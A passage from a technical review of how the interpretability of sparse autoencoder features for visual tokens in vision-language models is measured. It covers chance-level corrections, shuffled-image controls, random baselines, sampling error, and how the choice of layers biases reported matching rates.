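Kravets and colleagues also use a stricter test that partly avoids these problems. They call it spatial localization accuracy, and it has two stages. For each image and layer, they take the three strongest features and record which visual token activates each one most. A judge then keeps only the features whose label names an object that is present in the image and can be located in it. This removes irrelevant labels along with broad or abstract ones. The second stage needs no judge. The researchers used 380 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have drawn a rectangular box around each object from a fixed list of classes, and checked whether the recorded token lies inside the box of the object in question:

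$$\text{SLA} = \frac{\text{matched object features whose strongest token lies in the object's box}}{\text{all matched object features}}$$

In the invented photograph of the dog on the beach, the first stage would remove the contracts feature because it is irrelevant and the beach feature because COCO has no boxes for beaches. Only the dog feature would go on to the second stage, where it would succeed if its strongest activation fell within the dog's box rather than on the sand outside.

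The scores for all nine combinations of models are as follows:

| Language model | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.927 | 0.702 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.918 | 0.717 | 0.642 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.913 | 0.770 | 0.261 |

With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B-it, about four in five correctly matched object features activate most strongly outside the object. These all count as successes in the matching rate. Kravets and colleagues conclude that labels transfer from text to images with all three encoders and that only the spatial precision differs.

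A score of 0.201 may be no better than chance. The probability that a randomly chosen token falls inside an object's box equals the share of the image that the box covers. A box of 112 by 112 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 covers a quarter of it, or 64 of the 256 tokens. If the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, random positions would score about 0.20. Kravets and colleagues report neither the average box size nor the score for random positions. Chance can't explain DINOv2's high scores unless most boxes nearly fill the image, but using boxes still makes the test somewhat easier, since a rectangle around a dog also contains some of the grass or sand beside it.

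The score also covers only features that have already matched an object, so it cannot replace the matching rate. For example, one encoder might have 100 top features, of which 10 match an object and 9 of those activate in the right place, for a score of 0.90. Another might also have 100, of which 60 match and 42 of those activate in the right place, for a score of 0.70. The second scores lower but yields more than four times as many correctly located features. Kravets and colleagues do not report how many features match an object for each encoder, so the table does not show which encoder yields the most usable labels.

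Kravets and colleagues attribute the differences to how the encoders were trained. CLIP is trained to match whole pictures with whole captions, which does little to keep the content of each patch separate, whereas DINOv2's training requires each patch to preserve local detail. This is plausible, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the same CLIP encoder scores 0.201 with one language model and 0.642 with another. They suggest that the size of the language model also matters. Their results give this limited support, since LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B-it but reaches only 0.261 with CLIP. The combinations also differ in their SAEs, labels and separately trained adapters, any of which could affect which token activates a feature most. The researchers recorded the tokens at every layer but published only one score for each combination, so it is not known whether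 localization gets better or worse with depth.

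## How much matching chance would produce

Kravets and colleagues report a matching rate of 0.63 for VISTA in one of their tests. The strength of this evidence depends on the chance level, which is the rate at which unrelated labels, such as those taken from the wrong image, would pass. A matching rate of 0.63 would be strong evidence if the chance level were close to zero, but would mean very little if it were 60%. Neither matching-rate study measures the chance level.

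### From one label to three

Let $q$ again be the share of images that a label fits, this time according to the judge, so that it includes the judge's errors. Suppose that every top label has the same $q$ and that each fits or fails independently of the others. All $k$ labels then miss an unrelated image with probability $(1-q)^k$, and the chance level is

$$c = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

| Share of images a label fits | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 5$ |
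|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

If each image gets three labels and each label fits 28% of images, chance alone would produce VISTA's matching rate of 0.63, even if the features were unrelated to the images. Few labels for specific objects fit that many images, but labels such as "people", "outdoor settings" or "colours and shades" easily could.

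Real labels are not independent, and this can move the chance level in either direction. For an average $q$ of 0.20, the formula gives 0.49. If the three top features all concern dogs, their labels fit or fail together, and the chance level drops towards 0.20. If no two of the three labels could fit the same image, it would rise to 0.60. In general, the chance level lies between $q$ and the smaller of $3q$ and 1.

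Labels also differ in breadth. If each image has one top label that fits 60% of images and two that fit none, the average is still 0.20, but the chance level is 0.60. If instead a third of the images have three labels that each fit 60% of images, and the rest have only labels that fit none, the chance level is $(1 - 0.4^3)/3$, or 0.31. Images differ too, since more labels fit a crowded street than a bare wall. If any given label fits half the images with probability 0.35 and the other half with probability 0.05, the chance level is 0.43.

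These examples all have the same average label breadth, but their chance levels range from 0.20 to 0.60. Researchers therefore can't work out the chance level from average breadth alone and have to measure it directly.

### Shuffling the images

The simplest way to measure chance matching is a shuffled-image control. The researchers keep the top labels already found for each image but show the judge a different image from the same collection. The layer, the judge and its instructions stay the same. The share of mismatched pairs that the judge accepts is the chance level $c$ for that layer.

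In the invented beach example, the labels were about contracts, dogs and beaches. If the shuffle pairs them with a photograph of a kitchen, the judge should answer no. If it pairs them with a photograph of a dog in a park, the judge will answer yes. That answer rightly counts towards chance, because the label "dogs and dog breeds" would fit the photograph regardless of which image the label came from.

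The measured rate can then be corrected:

$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{R - c}{1 - c}$$

The correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa. It assumes that a share $\theta$ of the images match because their features respond to what is in the image, and that the rest match at the chance rate $c$. The matching rate is then $R = \theta + (1 - \theta)c$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected score. The score is 0 if an image's own labels pass exactly as often as another image's, and 1 if every image matches.

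Suppose that layer 18 has a rate of 0.54, as in the earlier example, and layer 6 has a rate of 0.45. If the labels at layer 18 are broader, the control might give 0.20 at layer 18 and 0.05 at layer 6. The corrected scores would be $0.34/0.80 = 0.425$ for layer 18 and $0.40/0.95 = 0.421$ for layer 6, so almost all of the 9-point difference between the layers would be due to chance matches.

Shuffling is a better control than drawing labels at random from the dictionary, because the features that images activate may have broader labels than the rest, and shuffling keeps those features. It also reveals when the features don't distinguish between images, which the raw rate can miss. If every image activated the same three features, one of them labelled "photography and images", a lenient judge might accept nearly all the images. The shuffled pairs would pass just as often, so the corrected score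 would be zero.

The matching rate expected by chance depends on the image collection. In a collection made up only of dog photographs, "dogs" fits every image, so the control would be near 1 and even a perfect dog feature would score about the same as the control. Researchers can make the test harder by pairing each beach photograph with another beach photograph, which tests whether the labels distinguish one beach scene from another rather than just beaches from kitchens.

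The control needs no new model runs, only one more verdict per image and layer. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a similar control in a different kind of experiment, which tests how vision-language models rate words for concreteness and imagery when a picture accompanies the word. The researchers shuffled the pictures across the words and kept the words, prompts, models and set of pictures the same. Matched pictures raised the ratings, but shuffled pictures did not do so consistently. The increase therefore came from the match between picture and word rather than from the presence of a picture. Shuffled pictures also generally made the ratings less accurate than a blank picture or no picture did.

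In some experiments the chance level is negligible. For example, none of 4,608 mismatched pairs of SAE features passed Li's test for equal effects, so the pass rates for true pairs need almost no correction. The chance level for the matching rate is unlikely to be negligible, because a label can fit an unrelated photograph much more easily than two unrelated features can have the same effect on a network.

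### What the existing comparisons say about chance

The published results limit how high the chance level could be. Kravets and colleagues report that the SAE constraint raised the matching rate about threefold on average for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it. No rate can exceed 1, so if they compared averages over layers, the unconstrained average was at most about one third. The chance level for the unconstrained model should be no higher, since labels ought to fit their own image at least as often as another image. This rules out a judge that accepts almost any label. But the chance level could be higher with the constraint, because the constrained model's top features may have broader labels.

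The results of Krojer and colleagues are harder to use for estimating chance. Their judge accepted 68% of visual tokens described by their own method, but only 32% and 24% of tokens described by two older methods, which compare each token with the language model's input and output vocabularies. The newer method's chance level could be above or below 24%. The older methods do find some fitting words, especially in late layers, so part of their score is genuine. But they also return many word fragments and punctuation marks, which a judge can easily reject. The newer method takes its words from captions of photographs, so they name common contents of photographs and would fit a random picture more often.

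Another experiment by Krojer and colleagues suggests that such a score depends only weakly on how precise the descriptions are. When they reduced the pool of possible descriptions to a thousandth of its size, the share of interpretable tokens, averaged over three models and four layers, fell only from 72% to 58%. They interpret this as a loss of detail rather than of interpretability. It could also mean that many tokens count as interpretable because they match words general enough to fit many images. Shuffling the images would distinguish the two explanations.

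The text-only baseline of Venhoff and colleagues cannot serve as a chance level either. A chance level estimates the matching rate when labels and images are unrelated, but in this baseline the language model receives the right content as text, so the features should respond to it. If the baseline were 0.70 and the visual rate 0.54, the visual tokens would seem to do nearly as well as text. They would achieve 68% of the baseline's margin above chance (0.34 of 0.50) if the chance level were 0.20, but only 20% (0.04 of 0.20) if it were 0.50.

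The baseline also contains chance matches, but they may be less common than in the visual rate. Features that respond to the fixed opening phrase of every text could take up places in the top three for many examples, leaving fewer for features about the content. A separate shuffled control for the text-only inputs would correct for this.

### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Research on text has shown how much a missing baseline can matter. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether SAE features look less interpretable when the language model underneath has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

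- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- the trained model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output words left in place
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the vector of every input token with fresh noise each time the token occurred

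Separate SAEs were trained on the residual stream at different depths, covering every layer in the smaller models and every fourth layer in the largest. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features per SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to classify whether the marks fell where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 on this test corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect discrimination.

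In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the 70-million-parameter model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The trend across layers did not distinguish trained from randomised versions either, since scores generally fell from early layers to late ones in both versions of the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Heap and colleagues found no such overall decline in the 1-billion-parameter model.

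The scores collapse in the control, where a word gets fresh noise at every occurrence. This suggests that random models do so well because they still give the same word much the same starting vector each time, and their layers leave enough of that vector intact for an SAE to find it. For example, one feature in a randomised model was active on "small", and the labelling model described it as covering adjectives of size. Such a feature is easy to label even though the network has computed nothing useful.

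Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as features came to respond to topics and not just to words, but stayed low in randomised models. A high average score can therefore come from features that detect single words. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run a randomised baseline and also measure how abstract the features are, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

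Earlier evidence was more favourable to the scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that their own small models also show a gap, and that chess is a poor guide to language because a useful chess concept need not be rare in the data. Their reply is reasonable, but their evidence comes from one model family, and they used several random seeds for only the smallest model.

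A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised the dictionary and left the model unchanged. It used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the base version of the model in both matching-rate studies. The researchers trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version, each dictionary direction could turn at most about 37 degrees from where it began. That version's features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE, on a test where guessing gives 0.50.

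That result is less damaging than it looks, because a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder completely, so that chance determined the direction each feature responded to, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Still, the small gap between 0.88 and 0.90 indicates that the score is poor at separating a dictionary that was free to learn from one whose learning was restricted.

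Random dictionaries do much worse on some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of 131,000 features on a retrieval task that includes formal mathematics. The two had nearly the same average number of active features per token, but the trained SAE performed clearly better. The comparison was not quite even, since 11% of the random features never activated on the sample used to set their threshold. Still, the result suggests that a random baseline is easier to beat when the task requires more of a feature than a plausible label.

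These results do little to establish what matching rate chance would produce. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues test labels on text, which is also what the labels are derived from. The matching rate for images is a harder test in this respect. A random model may well have a feature for the word "frisbee", but there is no reason for a picture of a frisbee to activate it unless something connects the picture to the word. When the language model is trained and frozen, an adapter can learn that connection by improving the captions. A random language model cannot write captions, so an adapter attached to it would have almost nothing to learn from.

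The finding applies more directly to Venhoff and colleagues' text-only baseline. If the text contains "frisbee", a feature that detects only that word can produce a fitting label, and a random transformer could have such a feature. A random transformer might therefore come close to the baseline, although no one has tested this. If it did, a visual rate near the baseline would show that pictures activate fitting features, but those features might only detect words.

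A randomised baseline for VISTA would have to preserve the language model and break the link between images and words. One option is to train the adapter with the usual SAE constraint but shuffle the captions among the images. Any remaining matches would come from features that suit captioned photographs in general. This would require a full training run, which Kravets and colleagues put at about 200 GPU-hours for the smaller models. The shuffled-image control addresses most of the same question and requires only extra verdicts.

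### Sampling error and the DomainNet test

Even a rate well above chance is an estimate from a limited number of images. For example, Kravets and colleagues used 500 images from DomainNet, which includes clip art, sketches, paintings and infographics, to check whether VISTA works on pictures unlike its training photographs. The matching rate was 0.58, compared with 0.63 on images like those used in training. They call the rates comparable and conclude that the alignment is structural and does not depend on the training set.

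Suppose that the 0.63 comes from 1,000 images, the number they give for their matching-rate evaluations, and that each image supplies one independent yes or no. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

The difference is 0.05 (95% interval about −0.003 to 0.103), so the data are compatible with both no drop and a drop of 10 points. They support the claim that most of the matching rate remains when the images change, but they do not show that the two rates are equal.

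The table of these rates names no layer. If both rates are averages over layers, each image contributes the share of layers at which it matched instead of a single yes or no. With 26 independent layers that each had the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 0.04 and 0.06, and the drop would be clear. Layers are not independent, since an image that matches at layer 17 will often match at layer 18. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of layers, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. Whether the drop is statistically distinguishable from zero thus depends on whether the rates are averages over layers, which Kravets and colleagues do not say.

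A difference in chance levels could also produce the reported drop or hide a larger one. A sketch of one object contains fewer things that a label could match by chance than a photograph of a busy street does. If the chance level were 0.25 for the photographs and 0.15 for DomainNet, both corrected scores would be 0.51. If the two chance levels were reversed, the corrected scores would be 0.56 for the photographs and 0.44 for DomainNet, a drop more than twice the reported one.

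Comparing two layers on the same images gives less sampling error than this test, because easy and hard images affect both rates alike. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images match at one layer and 540 at another, with 60 images gaining a match and 20 losing one. The standard error of the 4-point rise is then 0.9 points. If the two layers were treated as separate samples, it would be 2.2 points, and the rise could plausibly be noise. Calculating the smaller error requires the verdict for each image at each layer, not just the two published rates.

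## How the matching rate changes from layer to layer

Without the SAE constraint, the matching rate in Gemma models is low in the early layers and higher in the late ones. Both studies found this rise but describe its shape differently. Kravets and colleagues found no rise in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both papers report the rate by layer only in graphs, so the shape of the change is clearer than the exact rate at any one layer.

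### The rise in the Gemma models

Venhoff and colleagues measured the matching rate at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b-it. The rate is low in the early layers, climbs steeply in the middle-to-late ones and levels off around layer 18. At about the same depth, the text SAEs start to reconstruct the visual tokens well, using few active features. The researchers conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers and fully mapped onto them by this depth. The matching rate can't show that the mapping is full, because an image counts as a match even when two of its three top labels are wrong.

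The logit lens, an older technique, could not have traced this change through the whole network. It translates a residual stream vector directly into the words the model would output, which works only in late layers, where the vectors already resemble output words. An early layer can therefore score badly even on ordinary text. Each layer's SAE was trained on that layer's own vectors, so a low SAE score in an early layer needs another explanation.

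The paper gives no numerical threshold for convergence, and the layer at which two curves converge depends on the threshold. Suppose the matching rate for images is below the text-only baseline by 0.40 at layer 12, 0.20 at layer 15, 0.08 at layer 18 and 0.04 at layer 21. Of these layers, the first to count as converged is layer 15 if the gap must be at most 0.20, layer 18 if it must be at most 0.10, and layer 21 if it must be at most 0.05.

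Kravets and colleagues report replicating the late alignment in Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, but they describe the rise in the matching rate as gradual. They saw this pattern with DINOv2 in both models and with CLIP and I-JEPA in the smaller one. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it, the reconstruction and sparsity curves for images meet those for text only near the end of the network, after layer 18. Differences between the two protocols could change the shape of the curve, so layer 18 is best treated as the result of one measurement on one model, not as a fixed property of Gemma.

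*Line of Sight* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to LLaVA-NeXT, another vision-language model, and finds evidence that the model's representations become increasingly multimodal across layers. This is consistent with the matching rate rising in late layers, but the study did not measure that rate.

### Reconstruction error and sparsity

Both studies plot two other measures beside the matching rate, and neither of these needs labels or a judge. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between a visual token and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The sparsity measure is the average share of the dictionary that a visual token activates. For $n$ visual tokens and a dictionary of $D$ features,

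$$\mathrm{Err}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_{i,l} - \hat{x}_{i,l} \rVert_2^2, \qquad S(l) = \frac{1}{nD}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_{i,l} \rVert_0$$

where $x_{i,l}$ is visual token $i$ after layer $l$, $\hat{x}_{i,l}$ is its reconstruction, and $\lVert h_{i,l} \rVert_0$ is the number of features active on it. The name of the second measure is confusing, because a high value means that many features are active. When Venhoff and colleagues write that sparsity decreases in the later layers, they mean that fewer features are active there and the representation has become sparser.

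Each measure can mislead if used alone. The vector $(4, -3)$ in the earlier two-dimensional example has a sparsity value of 0, the lowest possible, but only because the SAE has reconstructed nothing. An SAE can also reconstruct an unfamiliar vector fairly well by activating hundreds of features at once. If a visual token activated 5% of the features in one of the smallest Gemma dictionaries, 819 features would be active, compared with about 79 for a text token. The three features shown to the judge would then describe very little of what the SAE detected in the token.

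The size of the error also depends on the length of the vector. The SAE rebuilt $(3, 4)$ as $(2.4, 3.2)$, with an error of 1. If both vectors were twice as long, the error would be 4, which is still 4% of the original vector's squared length. Layers add to the residual stream, so vectors are often longer in later layers, which makes raw errors from layers 5 and 20 hard to compare. Comparing visual tokens with text tokens at the same layer is safer. Venhoff and colleagues computed both measures on 5,000 examples for the visual tokens, the text tokens that accompany the image, and the text-only baseline. Even this comparison can mislead if the vectors for visual tokens are longer than those for text tokens. Dividing each error by the squared length of the original vector would remove this problem.

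Kravets and colleagues found that, with the constraint, visual tokens match the low error and low density of text from the first layer on. In the first five layers, the constraint's loss is this same error, so training lowers it directly. The drop in the number of active features is more informative, because no term in the loss penalizes active features.

Their DomainNet test shows that the two measures can diverge from the matching rate. VISTA's visual tokens had an average error of 6.49, against 6.92 for text, and activated 0.42% of the dictionary, against 0.48% for text. By both measures, the text SAEs represented the tokens as easily as text, but the judge found no fitting label for 42% of the images. Some of those failures would probably occur with text as well, but the researchers don't report a matching rate for text, so we can't tell how many.

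### LLaMA and the threefold gain

In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct without the constraint, the matching rate stays low at every layer. The other two measures are consistent with this, as visual tokens have a high reconstruction error and activate many features throughout the network. Kravets and colleagues conclude that late alignment is not universal among language models, and they suggest that LLaMA's internal space is harder for an adapter to reach without guidance. One exception is enough to rule out universality, but it cannot show which pattern is more common, since the other two language models both belong to the Gemma family.

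The constraint raises LLaMA's matching rates to about the level of Gemma's. The labels are the same with and without the constraint, so the low rates without it cannot be because LLaMA's SAEs have labels too poor to fit any picture.

The paper's best-known number is the threefold increase in the matching rate. The abstract presents it as a general result, and the introduction gives it as more than threefold on average, but the results section reports it for one combination, DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it. If the rate of 0.63 in the DomainNet comparison is an average over layers for that combination, the unconstrained average would be about 0.21.

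A threefold average gain can hide very different gains at different layers. The following invented rates for a four-layer model produce one:

| Layer | Without constraint | With constraint | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 55 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Average rate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40 | 3.0 |

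The constraint produces twelve times as many matches at layer 1 and a third more at layer 4. Dividing one average rate by the other gives an overall ratio of 3.0, while averaging the four ratios gives 5.6, because the tiny unconstrained rate at layer 1 inflates its ratio. Kravets and colleagues do not specify which calculation they used. The unconstrained rate in Gemma rises with depth, so the relative gain is probably largest in the early layers there too.

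### Which layers the training constrains

Researchers who report a matching rate choose which layers to measure and which to include in any average. If they use a constraint, they also choose which layers it applies to. These choices are easy to confuse. VISTA's constraint covers layers 0 to 4, but the published profiles extend far beyond layer 4.

The constraint can affect layers it does not cover, because the language model computes every layer from the adapter's output. If visual tokens resemble text vectors after layer 4, the later layers receive input closer to what they were trained on. The matching rate at layer 18 therefore shows whether the constraint's effect persists through 14 layers where the loss does not apply.

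Kravets and colleagues chose which layers to constrain by trying a series of settings, but only on DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it. Constraining more layers raised the average matching rate up to a threshold. When they constrained all 26 layers, the average fell slightly below its peak but stayed above the unconstrained average. The drop was in the last layers.

The paper does not explain this drop. One possibility is that in the last layers, where the unconstrained adapter already finds many fitting features, the extra penalty pulls the visual tokens towards vectors that the SAE rebuilds well but carry less information about the picture. The constraint's loss is also an average over the constrained layers, so going from five layers to 26 reduces each layer's weight from 1/5 to 1/26. That could weaken the effect in the early layers, but it wouldn't explain a drop in the last ones.

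The researchers weighed this average against the mean of four benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100. GQA, LLaVA-Bench and POPE already use that scale, and they rescaled the MME total, which has a maximum of 2,800 points. They say that the five-layer version, their final choice, preserves a good level of interpretability. This wording suggests that another version had a higher matching rate.

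Applying the same formula to their published scores gives the change in the mean that the five-layer constraint caused in each combination, in points:

| Language model | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | −0.1 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | −0.1 | −1.2 | −4.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | +6.9 | +4.4 | +3.3 |

The top left cell is the combination used in the sweep. Its loss is tiny partly because the researchers picked the version that scored closest to the unconstrained model, and partly because larger changes on individual benchmarks nearly cancel. Scores fell by 3.4 points on MME and 1.4 on GQA, but rose by 1.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.4 on POPE.

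The other eight cells were not used to choose the layers, so they are a fairer test of that choice. DINOv2's loss is equally small with the larger Gemma model, which suggests that selection doesn't fully explain it. CLIP and I-JEPA lose several points with Gemma-2-2B-it, and a different set of layers might have worked better for them. All three encoders gain with LLaMA, where constraining more layers might have caused no loss.

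Kravets and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the five-layer version a heuristic and expect that each architecture has a better set of layers. They could not have tested every set, because a 26-layer model has $2^{26} - 1$, or about 67 million, non-empty sets of layers, and each would need its own adapter.

### How the choice of layers decides a comparison

Suppose two groups each train a set of four SAEs for the same four-layer model, one for every layer. Set A has matching rates of 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. Set B has 0.45 at every layer. Which set has the more interpretable features depends on the layers in the comparison:

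| Layers compared | Set A | Set B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, averaged | 0.45 | 0.45 | tie |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | B |
| 3 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | A |
| 1 to 3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | B |
| 2 to 4 | 0.53 | 0.45 | A |
| Best layer of each set | 0.70 | 0.45 | A |

Leaving out either the first or the last layer breaks the tie, and which of the two is left out determines which average is higher. More images would not resolve this conflict, because with 1,000 images per set, the standard error of the difference between two averages is at most about 2.2 points. Both of the 8-point differences in the table would therefore be statistically significant, in opposite directions.

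The matching rate averaged over all layers is the probability that a randomly chosen image matches at a randomly chosen layer, but few people who use SAEs choose layers at random. Researchers who want to change what the model perceives by editing its visual tokens need labels that fit at the layers where they intervene, which for Kravets and colleagues are the first three in Gemma, so set B suits them better. Someone who only wants to see what the model has recognized in a picture can use any layer and would do better with set A, whose best layer has the higher matching rate.

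The average also depends on which layers are measured. If a group measures only layers 1, 2 and 4 to save money, set A's average is 0.40, which is lower than set B's, even though the two sets tie when every layer is included. Weighting each measured layer by the number of layers it represents can avoid this, provided the rate changes smoothly between measured layers.

Counting an image as a match if it matches at any layer would inflate the matching rate. If 26 layers each had a rate of 0.20 and matched independently, $1 - 0.8^{26}$, or 99.7%, of images would have at least one match. Layers tend to match on the same images, which lowers this figure, but it would still be a poor measure of any one layer. Kravets and colleagues avoid this problem by recording each match only for the layer at which it occurs.

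### Picking the best layer after looking

Many projects need only one layer and may choose it by measuring them all and taking the best. For example, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about eight SAEs for an image encoder, compared layers with an automated interpretability test. It found that layer 20 seemed to be the most monosemantic, meaning that its features came closest to responding to one concept each. The post suggests layer 20 as a reasonable alternative to layer 22, which earlier work had used more often. The test was not the matching rate, but choosing a layer by either measure raises the same statistical problem.

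The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose all 26 layers of a model have a true matching rate of 0.50. With 1,000 images, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 26 rates would on average be about two standard errors (3.1 points) too high, so the best layer would appear to have a rate of 0.53. But the errors are correlated because every layer is measured on the same images, and a correlation of 0.5 between layers would reduce the excess to 2.2 points. This is a small effect, but with 100 images and the same correlation, the excess would be about 7 points.

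Choosing the layer with the highest raw rate also favours errors that a larger sample does not reduce. That layer may rank first because its labels are broad or because the judge is lenient with broad labels. In the earlier example, ranking by raw rate would have put layer 18 ahead of layer 6 because layer 18's labels were broader. Running the shuffled-image control at every layer before choosing would prevent this.

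Researchers can choose the layer using half the images and report the matching rate on the other half, so that random error in the selection doesn't inflate the reported rate. With 500 images in the second half, the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points.

A comparison between methods is fair only if it treats both the same way. In the invented constraint example, the constrained model shows a twelvefold gain over the unconstrained one when both are compared at layer 1, but a gain of only one third when each uses its best layer. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a user who can pick any layer. That user gains much less from the constraint than the average suggests.

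### Comparing models of different depth

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the same layer number refers to a different stage of processing in each. Layer 18 is 69% of the way through Gemma-2-2B, 56% of the way through LLaMA and 43% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. Researchers can instead compare layers at the same relative depth, which would match layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B with about layer 22 in LLaMA and layer 29 in Gemma-2-9B.

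Relative depth is a sensible convention, but it assumes that a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. It could instead finish the early stages after the same number of layers and use the extra ones for something else. The two assumptions lead to different averages. Suppose that in both Gemma models the rate is 0.10 for the first ten layers and 0.60 afterwards. The average is then

$$\frac{10 \times 0.10 + 16 \times 0.60}{26} = 0.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.10 + 32 \times 0.60}{42} = 0.48$$

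for the smaller and the larger model. The larger model seems more interpretable by 7 points, yet the rise begins at the same layer and reaches the same level in both. If the rise came at the same relative depth, the averages would be equal. Plotting the profiles once against layer number and once against relative depth would show which assumption fits better.

The number of constrained layers raises the same problem. Kravets and colleagues constrained five layers in every model, which is 19% of the layers in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 12% in Gemma-2-9B. To keep the share at 19%, they would have had to constrain about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Gemma-2-9B. It is not known whether that would have changed the matching rates.

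### What a study should report

No standard exists for reporting these measurements. Gohil, Sheng and Feng point out in *ViSAEBench* that SAEs trained on image encoders also lack a standard protocol for comparison. They trained 60 such SAEs on five encoders and scored them on seven measures. Most of the variation came from the encoder, and the measures did not always give consistent results. Their SAEs differ from the text SAEs behind the matching rate, but these results are a reason to name the encoder with every score and to report more than one measure.

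For the matching rate, the choice of layers needs the same care. The two studies provide the following information about it:

| | Venhoff and colleagues | Kravets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers measured | all 26 | not listed, apparently all |
| Rate at each layer | graph only | graph only |
| Layers averaged | no average given | all evaluated layers in the sweep, not stated for the rate of 0.63 |
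| Layers constrained | none | 0 to 4 |
| Matching rate for text | at each layer | none |
| Shuffled-image control | none | none |

A table of the rate at each layer would supply most of the missing information, because readers could compute whatever average they need. It should show whether layer numbering starts at 0, since layer 18 is the nineteenth layer if it does. It should also list the rates for text and for shuffled images at each layer. If the study singles out one layer, the researchers should explain how they chose it and whether they used the same images for the choice and for the reported rate.

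Publishing the individual verdicts would be even better, because other researchers could then compare layers image by image. For 1,000 images and 26 layers, this would be a very small file of 26,000 yes-or-no entries.

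## What a low rate in early layers shows

Venhoff and colleagues infer from the low rates in Gemma's early layers that there is a "fundamental misalignment" between the image encoder's output and the first layers of the language model, and they question whether adapters are the best way to connect the two. Later researchers dispute this. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens resemble text even at the input of the language model. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) report alignment after the first layer of a newer Gemma model.

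The argument for misalignment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In early layers, the labels of the strongest features rarely fit the image.
2. If a visual token expressed the image's content in the terms the model uses for text, the labels of its strongest features would fit.
3. Therefore, early visual tokens do not express the image in those terms.

The finding that labels rarely fit in early layers is fairly safe. Chance matches and a lenient judge would both raise the rate, so correcting for them would lower it further. But a low rate is much weaker evidence about what the tokens contain. The dictionary at an early layer may lack a suitable feature or label. The token's vector may be too long, or too far from ordinary text vectors, for the SAE to decompose correctly. The token may also express its content in a form that text takes only at a later layer, which the early SAE was not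 trained on.

### A changing dictionary and a nearly constant token

The matching rate could rise across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b-it even if a visual token passed through all of them unchanged. Each layer's output has its own SAE with different labels, so the labels assigned to the token could still go from wrong to right.

Some real models come close to this case. Krojer and colleagues compared tokens at each layer with the same tokens at the input, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for visual tokens, but often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens. Even a cosine of 0.8 allows for real change, since 36% of the vector's squared length is then at right angles to the input vector. They also tested OLMo, LLaMA 3 and Qwen2, not Gemma 2. But if Gemma's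 visual tokens are similarly stable, much of the rise in the matching rate could come from the dictionaries.

Text dictionaries do differ a great deal with depth. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured this from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. For each feature they computed two lists of scores over the vocabulary:

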